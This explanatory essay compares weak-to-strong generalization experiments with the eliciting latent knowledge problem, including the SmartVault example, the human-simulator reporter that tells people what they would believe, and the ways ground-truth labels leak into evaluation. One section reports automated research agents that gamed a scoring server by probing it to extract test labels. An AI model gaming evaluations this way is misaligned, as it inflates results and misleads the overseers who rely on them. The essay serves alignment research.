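# How weak-to-strong experiments differ from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

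## The weak-to-strong experiment and the eliciting latent knowledge problem

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem is how to train a model to report what it knows about the world when people cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on alignment theory, posed it in December 2021. Weak-to-strong generalization refers both to an effect and to the experiments that look for it. In these experiments, researchers fine-tune (further train) a capable model on the answers of a less capable one, errors included, and then test whether the capable model has learned the truth or the mistakes. A team at OpenAI introduced the experiments in December 2023.

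Weak-to-strong experiments and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) both involve a supervisor who understands less than the supervised system, and researchers often read the experimental results as evidence about the theoretical problem. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI encouraged that reading in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where they call their setting a "general methodology for empirically studying problems like ELK and honesty", with honesty meaning that a model reports what it believes. How much the results show about ELK depends on the details of the two setups, which differ in more ways than their shared vocabulary suggests.

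### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the problem using the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. Its many sensors and actuators combine in ways too complicated for the owner to work by hand, so the owner builds an AI system to do it. The core of that system is a predictor, a learned model that uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show if the system carries those actions out. People watch samples of predicted footage and judge whether the outcome looks good. Another model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure tries many action sequences and executes one whose predicted footage scores well.

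The owner cares about the diamond, but the judgments are only about footage of it. The final footage shows a diamond on its pedestal whether a plan stops a robber, swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing an untouched room. These plans all score the same, so the search does not favour the one that protects the diamond. Extra cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues do not object to them, but they decline to rely on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat any set of sensors. They also dislike the prospect of people installing more and more cameras to protect the diamond from their own security system.

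The machine contains the information that the owner lacks. Suppose a robber puts up a screen with a picture of the diamond on it, takes the real diamond, and leaves, and the screen later rips. A predictor that correctly forecasts all of this footage, including the rip, must represent the screen somewhere in its internal calculation. The latent world state is everything the predictor represents as happening, including events that no sensor shows. ELK is the task of extracting that state as answers to questions.

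Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge and consider only cases where nobody would dispute what the model knows. A wrong answer counts as a failure only if it meets three conditions. The model must understand the question, for instance by being able to predict how people would use the words in it. The answer must be plainly wrong about something concrete, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The model must also know that the answer is wrong, which is clearest when it correctly predicts the consequences of an event but its answer denies that the event happened. The problem excludes borderline cases of tampering and questions about what an AI is "trying" to do.

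To get answers, they attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter is a second output, or "head", that shares the internal computation the predictor uses to work out what is going on and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truthful "no" would let people reject the plan even if they could not understand how the tampering worked.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

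A reporter has to learn from labelled examples, and people can supply reliable labels only for situations they understand. The obvious approach, which Christiano and colleagues take as their baseline, is to collect such situations by having a weak AI operate the vault for a while. People can follow its simple plans from the footage and the list of actions, and when it tampers with a sensor, it does so clumsily and in full view. People answer questions about these episodes, and the reporter trains on their answers. The owner then asks the reporter the same questions about the strong system's plans, which nobody can follow. This might work because the predictor has already computed what happened, so the most natural way to answer may be to translate that into words. Christiano and colleagues find this hope plausible on its face.

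They object that a quite different reporter would do equally well in training. To describe it exactly, they assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables with probabilistic links between them. Fixing the variables one can observe gives probabilities for all the others. The people who label the data also reason with a Bayes net, but with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the problem, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

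The direct translator is the reporter that the owner wants. It finds the diamond's location in the predictor's variables, checks which human category covers that location, and answers accordingly. The human simulator ignores nearly all of those variables. It takes only the footage and the actions, which are all a person would have had to go on, simulates a person's reasoning about them, and outputs that person's conclusion.

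When the weak AI blocks the camera in plain sight, a person can see what has happened, so both reporters give the same correct answer. They differ when the strong system swaps the diamond for a fake that no viewer would notice. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is on its pedestal. The training data contains no such cases, so both reporters have the same loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). Labelling mistakes would favour the human simulator, which would have the lower loss because it reproduces a person's mistakes and the direct translator does not. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, since the problem exists even without mistakes.

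### What would count as a solution

ARC judges proposals by their worst case. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" then looks for a possible, though perhaps unlikely, situation in which that method would produce a reporter that gives an answer the model knows to be wrong. One such situation is enough to reject the proposal. Christiano and colleagues tested several richer datasets and several penalties on undesirable reporters this way and found a counterexample each time, though they consider some of the counterexamples far from conclusive. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50 percent.

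The full statement of the eliciting latent knowledge problem starts with an ordinary model, its loss function and its training procedure. A solution must supply a modified model and training procedure that use a similar amount of computation and do the original job about as well and as fast. The modified model must also not answer any question a person asks with an answer it unambiguously knows to be worse than another.

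The standard is this strict because a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability may fail soon after they pass that level, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. Christiano and colleagues grant that things may turn out better, and note that some people are optimistic about alignment because they expect ELK to be easy in practice, even for very capable systems. These people expect a reporter trained on questions with confident answers to be honest on the rest too. The counterexample doesn't refute them, because it shows only that a bad reporter fits the data, not that training would find it. Experiments on real neural networks can provide evidence about which reporter training finds.

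### The weak-to-strong recipe

Burns and colleagues started from a similar worry. Companies train chatbots largely on human ratings, which works well while people can tell good behaviour from bad. People can no longer do that once a model writes a million lines of intricate code. The team wanted to study this situation before it arrived, so they used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system. For each task, they did three things.

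1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on ground-truth labels, that is, on the correct answers. This model is the weak supervisor. It then labelled a fresh set of examples, and these weak labels contain whatever errors it makes.
2. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on ground-truth labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, which stands for what the large model can do on the task under perfect supervision.

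One dataset Burns and colleagues used is SciQ, in which the model judges whether candidate answers to science questions are correct. For language tasks like this one, they split the data in half. They trained the small model on the correct labels for one half and had it predict labels for the other, then trained the large model on those predictions. They measured performance on a separate test set with correct labels.

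The student might outperform its supervisor because it is a large model that has already learned a great deal in pretraining. If it has a good internal notion of which science answers are correct, the weak labels only need to indicate which of its many abilities the trainer wants it to use. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on open models, explains this in Bayesian terms: the weak labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rough heuristics than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. However, the training objective rewards the student for reproducing the weak labels, including the wrong ones, and Burns and colleagues point out that with infinite data, plain fine-tuning should end in perfect imitation.

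The two possible outcomes resemble the two reporters in the vault. A student that answers correctly where its supervisor errs behaves like the direct translator, and one that copies the errors behaves like the human simulator, a term Burns and colleagues also use. The long-run goal is also much like ARC's baseline. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a companion post, describes the eventual aim as training a large model on questions humans can answer, though less accurately than the model could, so that it generalizes the concept of truth to questions humans can't answer.

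To express the outcome in one number, Burns and colleagues use the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$
\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}
$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60 percent of the test cases right, the strong student 75 percent and the strong ceiling 80 percent. The student has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly gets a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as if it had been trained on ground-truth labels gets 1. Because PGR is relative to the ceiling, a student with a high PGR can still make many errors, and the one in this example gets a quarter of the cases wrong.

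### What the experiments found

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Students almost always beat their supervisors on 22 language datasets, which covered topics including ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 20 percent even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50 percent for the largest students. On chess puzzles, where the model must find the best next move, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size. Results were poorest on reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Students usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap on this task, and almost never more than 20 percent. This matters because reward modelling is the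 task closest to how companies align chatbots.

Some simple changes to the training helped, but none helped in every setting. One added a loss term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. Passing labels up through models of intermediate size improved the chess results but did little for language tasks and nothing for reward modelling. Burns and colleagues were also surprised to find that larger students repeated their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did.

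EleutherAI had a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters supervise a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was positive on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. On four others, every model was already nearly perfect. The group's attempts to improve on the basic method mostly failed, and the group suggests that plain fine-tuning may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about such tasks.

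By 2026 the recipe had become a test problem for automated research. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five more days and reached 0.97. Their best method also scored 0.94 on a mathematics dataset and 0.47 on a coding one. The technical account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a setup that kept much of the original design. A small model provides labels, a larger one learns from them, held-out ground-truth labels determine the score, and all three datasets are binary classification. Unlike the original, the setup allowed methods that draw on the strong model without relying on generalization from weak labels, and it scored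 the results on unfamiliar test cases as well as on an in-distribution test, one whose cases come from the same process as the training cases. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' better methods, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

A PGR of 0.97 does not mean that ELK is close to solved, even for small models. One reason is that PGR compares average scores over a test set, while ELK requires success in the worst case. The headline figures for language tasks are also medians across datasets. A PGR of 0.10 would be a bad result by either standard, but a student can recover nearly the whole gap and still fail on every case of one rare kind. In the vault example, that rare kind may be the one that matters, because the search procedure selects plans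 that score well, and a plan that gets a false "yes" from the reporter scores well. Burns and colleagues propose a related experiment as future work, in which another model is optimized against a reward model produced by weak-to-strong training to test whether the reward model remains reliable.

### The two setups part by part

The two setups differ in other ways too, but the gap between an average and a worst case would remain even without those differences. The right-hand column of the table describes the 2023 design.

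| Part | ELK, in the SmartVault | Weak-to-strong experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises | People who see the footage and the actions | A small model that has learned from ground-truth labels |
| What is trained | A reporter that draws on the internal state of a predictor | One large pretrained model |
| What the questions are about | The latent world state, such as whether the diamond is in the room | Dataset items, such as whether a science answer is correct |
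| Where the labels are right | On the cases that people understand; the other cases have no reliable labels | On many cases throughout the training set, with errors mixed in |
| Which cases matter at the end | Plans that people cannot follow, unlike any in training | Held-out items from the same dataset |
| How one checks success | By argument: the breaker finds no case of a knowingly wrong answer | By average score against ground-truth labels |

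The top row gives the analogy, in which the small model stands in for the people. The rows below it contain four structural disanalogies, which are differences in how the experiment is built rather than in which models or data it uses. The experimenter has ground-truth labels and uses them to train the supervisor, set the ceiling and score the student, whereas the vault's owner has none for the plans that matter. The experiment's test cases resemble its training cases, unlike the vault's. The experiment's tasks are classification with known answers. Chess is a partial exception because the model writes out a move, but each puzzle still has a known best move. Finally, a single model in the experiment both learns the labels and gives the answers, so there is no predictor separate from the part that reports on it.

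The row on labels is about which cases have correct labels, not how many labels are wrong. In the vault, the labels are right on the easy cases and missing on the hard ones, whereas in the experiment, right and wrong labels are mixed across the same pool of cases. The strong student therefore has to avoid copying errors even though its training rewards copying them, a difficulty the reporter doesn't face in ARC's baseline, where the labels are perfect. The reporter, unlike the student, has to extend its answers to situations unlike any that people have labelled. In some separate tests, Burns and colleagues trained models on easy cases with correct labels and tested them on hard ones, which they call easy-to-hard generalization. They consider it unclear which arrangement is more relevant to superhuman models.

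"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also lists two disanalogies, separate from the four structural ones. The first, imitation saliency, is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, while the students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting a small model's errors. Copying the supervisor may therefore be easier to avoid now than later. The second, pretraining leakage, is that the students had probably seen questions much like the test questions in human-written text, which may make their knowledge easier to bring out than knowledge that no such text contains.

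Both of these depend on what particular models have learned, so changing the models can remove them without changing the recipe. Burns and colleagues removed pretraining leakage this way in a small experiment on images. AlexNet, an older image classifier, supplied the weak labels. The students were probes, small classifiers that learn from a larger model's internal activations while that model stays fixed. The larger models came from the DINO family, which had learned from images without labels. The students recovered 58 percent of the gap with one DINO model and 42 percent with another.

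## When a difference between an experiment and its target matters

The DINO students had never seen a classification label before the experiment and still outperformed AlexNet, so pretraining leakage can't explain that result. Few of the differences between weak-to-strong experiments and the problems they represent have been tested so directly, yet researchers often draw conclusions about future systems without such a test. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) describes the experiments as a way to verify techniques for aligning superhuman models. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) presents a method that skips potentially harmful weak labels. It concludes that the method can help align future superhuman models, based on results from three of OpenAI's language benchmarks, all binary classification.

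In an appendix on methodology, Burns and colleagues call a setup analogous if its results do not rely on assumptions that will break down in the future. They ask researchers to list the assumptions behind their results and then do a sensitivity analysis, varying those assumptions to see whether the results hold. Under their definition, a difference matters if the result depends on a feature of the experiment that the target lacks. The model family is probably not such a feature, at least for the finding that students beat their supervisors, since EleutherAI found the same with Qwen and Llama models. The students' lack of practice at predicting their supervisors may well be such a feature.

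Whether a difference matters depends on the target problem. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI want to align the first model that can automate alignment research, which they assume will be only moderately superhuman. They suggest that the gap between supervisor and student might be at most four orders of magnitude in effective computing power. ARC wants a method that keeps working far beyond that point. An experiment with a modest gap could therefore be analogous to OpenAI's problem but not to ARC's.

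### Four kinds of conclusion

A difference between an experiment and its target may undermine one conclusion drawn from the experiment without affecting another. Most conclusions people draw from weak-to-strong experiments are of four kinds: that something can happen, that one method beats another, that an effect has a certain size, and that a method fails.

In 1983 the psychologist Mook defended artificial laboratory studies partly by arguing that they show what can happen, even if it rarely does. Weak-to-strong experiments similarly show that a student can beat its supervisor. Pretraining leakage may inflate the size of the effect, but it doesn't undermine that conclusion, even on SciQ, because the students did beat their supervisors. But the SciQ result doesn't support the separate claim that weak labels can bring out knowledge found in no text.

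The best method in an experiment can remain the best even when a change to the setup makes the effect much smaller. To test what happens when the student can easily copy its weak supervisor, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt, giving the supervisor's answer and asking what the student thought. Plain fine-tuning then recovered an average of 0.2 percent of the performance gap, compared with around 20 percent on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, an extra training term that reinforces the student's own predictions, the average fell from around 80 percent to 4.6 percent. The confidence loss still did better than plain fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence for the ranking. The gain came from several of the tasks, and the reported uncertainty of 10.8 percentage points is more than twice the average.

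The ranking of prompting against fine-tuning looks more fragile. With a few weakly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest students did about as well as they did after plain fine-tuning on weak labels, and sometimes better. Burns and colleagues conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting may work especially well on tasks that are likely to appear in text. If so, fine-tuning could do better than prompting on knowledge that no text contains, and the present near-tie would be a poor basis for choosing between them. The finding that students can beat their supervisors would still hold.

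A reported failure may reflect the limits of the models in the experiment. Wen and colleagues found that research directions involving reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or examples in the prompt mostly failed. They attribute this to the limited abilities of their small models and think the same directions might work on more capable ones. The stronger of their two models had 4 billion parameters. The failures are therefore weak evidence about how those directions would work on more capable models, but model size doesn't change the finding that another method recovered nearly the whole performance gap between the same two models.

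### Three questions about a difference

Because a difference can affect one conclusion and not another, it makes sense to ask the following questions separately for each conclusion:

1. Does the result depend on the difference?
2. Which way does the difference push the result?
3. Can an experiment remove it?

Future models may find it easier to copy people than today's students find it to copy small models, a worry called imitation saliency. Burns and colleagues used an artificial supervisor to test whether ease of copying affects the results. They trained a simple classifier on some of the numbers that a mid-sized model uses internally to represent SciQ questions. The student was the same type of classifier but had access to all the numbers, so it could reproduce all the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes. It barely improved on the supervisor.

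The team then made new labels by flipping correct answers at random until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisor's. These errors had no pattern for the student to learn, and it became far more accurate than its labels. Only the predictability of the errors had changed, so the result does depend on that predictability.

The direction of the bias is also fairly clear. If future models can copy their supervisors more easily than today's students can, the experiment makes weak-to-strong training look better than it is. A reported success is then less convincing, and a reported failure more so. For instance, plain fine-tuning did poorly on reward modelling even under conditions that made copying unusually hard.

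The sentence added to the prompt removes the difference but overcorrects, because a future model may be good at guessing what a person would answer but will not usually see that answer next to the question. For this one difference, the original and modified experiments are best treated as the two ends of a range, which for the confidence loss runs from under 5 percent to about 80 percent. That range is too wide to be a good estimate, but it suggests that the next thing to measure is how readily models learn the errors that people make.

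Testing on more datasets would not have revealed any of this. Russo (2009) points out in *Comparative process tracing* that "external validity", the usual term for whether a finding holds outside the study, can mean either generalizing from a sample to a larger population or generalizing to populations and settings other than those studied. Good results on 22 language datasets are evidence about other language datasets, but much weaker evidence about a setting in which the student can predict its supervisor well.

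### Failure in an easier setting

People often treat an experiment like this as an easier version of the target problem. On that view, a method that fails in the experiment will also fail on the target problem, but success in the experiment proves little. Burns and colleagues reason this way when they take the shortcomings of plain fine-tuning as evidence that training on human ratings will scale poorly to superhuman models.

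A method's failure in the experiment implies that it would fail on the target only if the experiment is easier in every respect that affects the method. The inference doesn't hold if the experiment has an obstacle that the target lacks, or if the target has a resource that the experiment lacks. The errors in the weak labels are such an obstacle, since the labels in ARC's baseline have no errors. The target may also have such a resource, a more capable model.

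A method can also fail because of how researchers ran the test. When one of the automated agents' methods gave no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4, Wen and colleagues suspected that they had not drawn out what the model knew, because they had asked it to choose between A and B without reasoning first. Methods can also keep working on larger models. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that automated researchers had found fixes for ten alignment failures, and that the methods remained effective on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used in the search. That is encouraging, but the increase is small compared with four orders of magnitude in computing power.

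The other half of the inference, that success proves little, is too strong when the experiment is harder than the target in some respect. One example is an earlier design called sandwiching, which Cotra, who co-wrote the original statement of the ELK problem, proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only judge the outcome. This design has the advantage over the weak-to-strong design that its supervisors are people and so make human mistakes, but working with people is slower.

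In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant. Participants answered difficult exam questions and questions about long stories that they had only five minutes to consult. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

| Average accuracy | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
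|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |

The participants could talk to the assistant but could not inspect or retrain it. This limited their options, so Bowman and colleagues consider a success nearly as strong as one without the restriction. A failure would have meant much less, because inspecting or retraining the assistant might have worked.

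The experiment was easier than its target in another respect, because participants saw the correct answer after each question. They never had to judge without feedback whether their way of questioning the assistant was reliable enough, which is a large part of the difficulty of overseeing a system nobody can check. Even on the exam questions where their combined vote showed the greatest possible confidence, it was right only 81 percent of the time. Bowman and colleagues do not think their results justify relying on the technique for more capable systems. Since the experiment was harder than its target in one way and easier in another, calling it "easier" or "harder" overall would not settle what its results imply.

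### The extrapolator's circle

Judging which differences matter seems to require knowing how the target behaves, and anyone who knew that would not need the experiment. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel discusses this general problem, called the extrapolator's circle, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Trott's review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, points out a problem with trying to avoid the circle by assuming that the experiment and target are alike until someone finds a relevant difference. This rule makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least.

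Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice, so it was unclear which animal was the better guide to humans. People exposed to aflatoxin had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which can itself cause liver cancer. A trial that deliberately exposed people would have been unethical.

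Steel's reply to the circle is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the steps by which the cause produces its effect in the animal, then compare only the steps where a relevant difference between animal and human is likely. It is especially useful to compare a late step that any effect must pass through, because if the cause still acts on that step in humans, no earlier difference can have blocked it. For aflatoxin, the early stage of metabolism was similar in all three species, but at a later stage mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Together with studies of human cells outside the body, this indicated that the rat was the better model, without anyone having to observe the whole process in a living person.

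Something similar is possible here. How easily a model learns its supervisor's errors looks like one step in the process that leads a student to copy its supervisor or to answer truthfully. Researchers can measure that step with human labels and existing models, without waiting for a system that nobody can supervise. But the biologists already knew a good deal about how animals metabolize poisons and where species tend to differ, while there is no comparable account of why fine-tuning leads to one generalization rather than another. Burns and colleagues list what makes a concept easy to elicit as an open question.

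Even where the strategy works, it does not give the size of an effect. Russo explains that Steel's central theorem allows researchers to infer only that a cause has a positive effect in the target. A PGR of 0.8 in the experiment would therefore not carry over as a PGR of 0.8 elsewhere.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, raises a more serious difficulty. With aflatoxin, people had already been exposed and developed cancers, and the question was whether the exposure had caused the cancers. Policymakers more often want to predict the effect of something nobody has tried in the target. Suppose free bed nets reduce malaria in one region, and a planner wants to know whether they would do the same in a region that has never had them. People there might use the nets for fishing, but the planner can't learn this from existing statistics because nobody there has received a net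 yet. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process separately, such as whether the insecticide works on local mosquitoes, and asking residents how they would use a net.

Predicting whether a reporter will be honest about plans that nobody can understand is a problem of this kind, but harder in that the answers are harder to check. Health workers can count malaria cases after people receive the nets, whereas the vault's owner can't check a trained reporter's answers about those plans unless a later event, such as the screen ripping, reveals that one is false. Researchers can still test parts of the process in the systems they have, but to score the reporter's honesty they need experiments in which they already know the right answers.

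## What the experimenter does with the ground-truth labels

In a weak-to-strong experiment, the experimenter knows the right answer to every item and uses these answers to train the weak supervisor, set the strong ceiling, score the strong student, and choose among training methods, settings and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). The owner of the vault can't do any of this for the plans that matter. Only some uses of the labels affect the student, so not every use is a flaw.

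Scoring the student against the ground-truth labels doesn't affect its answers, because its training is already over. The strong ceiling is a separate copy of the model trained on ground-truth labels, so its training affects the performance gap recovered (PGR) but not the student.

Training the supervisor on ground-truth labels affects the student through the weak labels. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were mostly well calibrated, meaning that answers the supervisor gives a probability of 80 percent are right about 80 percent of the time. People judging plans they can't follow get no such training, and their confidence may be a much worse guide to their errors. The experiment therefore favours methods that rely on the supervisor's confidence. One such method, found by Wen and colleagues' automated agents, trains the student first on the half of the examples about which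 the supervisor is most confident, and it reached a PGR of 0.68. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade pupils supervise today's strongest models, which would be one way to check how much this matters.

The experimenter trains many students without ground-truth labels, then uses those labels to pick the best one to report. In ELK, someone with ground-truth labels for the cases where the direct translator and the human simulator differ could train reporters in different ways until one matched the labels. An experimenter who selects students by ground truth is therefore using labels to do part of what a solution to ELK would have to do without them.

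### When to stop training

Using the ground-truth labels just to choose when to stop training can improve the results a lot. When the supervisor is much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rises and then falls as it learns the supervisor's errors, sometimes well before it has gone through the training data once. Burns and colleagues measured the gain from stopping when accuracy on the ground-truth test labels was highest. On language tasks, PGR was about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, and about 10 points higher than when held-out weak labels were used to decide when to stop. On reward modelling, it was about 5 points higher than at the end of training. These figures may be slightly too high, since the highest point on a noisy curve is partly due to luck.

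Burns and colleagues call ground-truth stopping cheating and don't count it as a valid method. For their main language results, they use the weak labels to decide when to stop training, which someone without ground truth could also do. Their chess and reward-modelling runs continue for a fixed length. The headline results therefore don't include the gains from ground-truth stopping. A more optimistic figure, a PGR of 30 to 40 percent on reward modelling, does include them, along with gains from extra training on the text of the chats.

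The same problem arises in research on image classifiers that learn from faulty labels, where many studies report the best test accuracy a model reached at any point in training. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) also reports the test accuracy at the point where the model did best on faulty validation labels, which someone without correct labels could identify. The difference between the two numbers shows how much a result depends on access to correct labels, and it would be useful for every weak-to-strong study to report both.

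The confidence loss, which reinforces the student's own predictions, looks good here because it depends less on knowing when to stop training. Nobody could choose that point well without ground-truth labels. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, choosing it with ground-truth labels instead of weak ones added 15 points to plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

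However, the confidence loss does contain some label information. In each batch of examples, it sets a threshold so that exactly half of the student's predictions count as "true". This suits the language datasets because Burns and colleagues had used ground-truth labels to balance them. The thresholding made little difference in most cases but helped significantly in a few. For unbalanced data, they recommend estimating the proportion of true examples from the weak labels. In the vault, that estimate would be wrong if people overlooked most of the tampering.

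### Choosing among ten methods

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated students against ground truth many times while developing their methods. To limit the effect of these evaluations, they held out both GPT-4 (their largest model) and about half of the language tasks throughout the project. They tuned their methods' settings using only smaller models and eight of the 22 datasets.

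Suppose a supervisor gets 60 percent of the test items right and the strong ceiling is 80 percent. An experimenter tries ten training methods, which produce students with accuracies of 62, 63, 64, 65, 66, 68, 69, 71, 74 and 78 percent.

| How the experimenter chooses | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on ground-truth labels | 78% | 0.9 |
| At random | 68% on average | 0.4 |
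| Highest agreement with weak labels, in a bad case | 62% | 0.1 |

The bad case arises because the best student has to disagree with its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor labels 100 true-or-false items and gets 60 right. The best student keeps 57 of those correct answers and corrects 21 of the 40 mistakes, so it gets 78 items right and agrees with the supervisor on 76. The worst student keeps all 60 correct answers but corrects only two mistakes, so it agrees with the supervisor on 98 items and looks far better to anyone who has only the weak labels.

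The student with 78 percent really is better than the others, and it would do about as well on new items of the same kind. But choosing the method with the highest score can produce an apparent gain where there is none. Suppose all ten methods have a true accuracy of 68 percent and the test has 400 items. Each score then has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, and if the scores vary independently, the highest of the ten will be about 3.6 points too high on average. The experimenter would report a PGR of about 0.58 for a method whose true PGR is 0.4. Scoring the chosen method again on a fresh test set would correct this.

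Holding out tasks removes that kind of luck, but the experimenter still benefits from having used labels to choose a method. Whether this is a problem depends on how well the choice carries over. The vault's owner could also try methods on tasks with known answers and use the best one in the vault. A held-out task is a fair test of this approach only if moving from one language benchmark to another resembles moving from questions people can check to questions they can't. People can check the answers in all 22 datasets, so good results on the held-out ones are weak evidence about the vault.

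Some evidence also suggests that a method chosen on one kind of task may not carry over very far to others. Burns and colleagues found that a different method worked best for each kind of task, and they could tell which because they had ground truth for all of them. Someone with labels only for chess would have chosen to pass labels up through intermediate models, and would have missed the extra training on chat text that worked best on reward modelling.

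### Agents that optimize the score

Automated agents can use ground truth to make choices on a much larger scale. Wen and colleagues removed the labels from their agents' working environment, but let the agents submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned a PGR. They concede that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which is used for making choices rather than for the final score. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the highest-scoring version, and used it to train the next generation.

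Some agents extracted the labels. When there are only two possible answers, an agent can change one prediction and see which version gives the higher PGR. The agents did this for the five items they were least certain about. Limiting submissions suppressed such tricks only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a related study of agents that repair alignment failures, mentions the further risk that a method might secretly use benchmark data and still pass the automated review before it runs.

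The agents' PGR of 0.97 therefore comes from weak-to-strong training combined with a long search guided by ground truth. Results on datasets outside that search are better evidence, and they were mixed. The agents' best method for chat data also worked on mathematics and, less well, on coding. According to Anthropic, the second-best method reached a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the student's answers before any training, which were much worse for code. Even in these tests, they allowed the methods' settings to be tuned to the new datasets. Someone without labels for the coding problems could have suspected the failure from how the method works, but couldn't have measured it.

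### Methods that train without labels

Some methods train without labels to avoid copying a supervisor's mistakes, but the experimenter may still use labels elsewhere. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), from 2022, trains a probe on a model's activations for pairs of contradictory inputs, such as a question followed by "yes" and the same question followed by "no". Its training loss is low when the probe gives the two inputs confident and opposite scores. This produces a direction in the activations that separates the pairs, but the experimenter still has to decide which end of the direction means "true" and which of the model's layers to read.

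Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, use labels for both decisions. They choose the layer where CCS did best on a set of school mathematics problems, and the sign that better ranks true statements above false ones. Choosing the sign takes only one bit of information, but it turns a probe that ranks a true statement above a false one 30 percent of the time into one that does so 70 percent of the time, so no probe can end up below 50 percent. Even a probe with random weights then tends to score above chance, which makes the paper's random probes a better baseline than chance. The paper mainly concludes that existing methods fail on more realistic data, and the failures are more convincing because the methods had help from labels.

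Finding the sign doesn't require ground truth. One of the automated agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, uses the layer with the lowest CCS loss and the sign that agrees with most of the weak labels. This works if the supervisor is right more often than not. The method wouldn't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, though, because both agree with most human labels.

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) goes further and has a model write its own training labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels $D$ that maximizes

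$$
U(D) = \alpha \cdot P(D) - I(D)
$$

Here $P(D)$ is mutual predictability, the sum of the log probabilities that the pretrained model assigns to each item's label given all the other items and their labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same mathematics problem that are both labeled "true". $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The search starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises $U$ and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, but less often as the search goes on. Finally, the model trains on the resulting labels.

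ICM's results are close to those of training on correct labels. It scored 77 percent against 78 on judging mathematics solutions, and 91 against 92 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On guessing from blog posts which of two authors is a man, ICM scored 80 percent, while people scored about 60.

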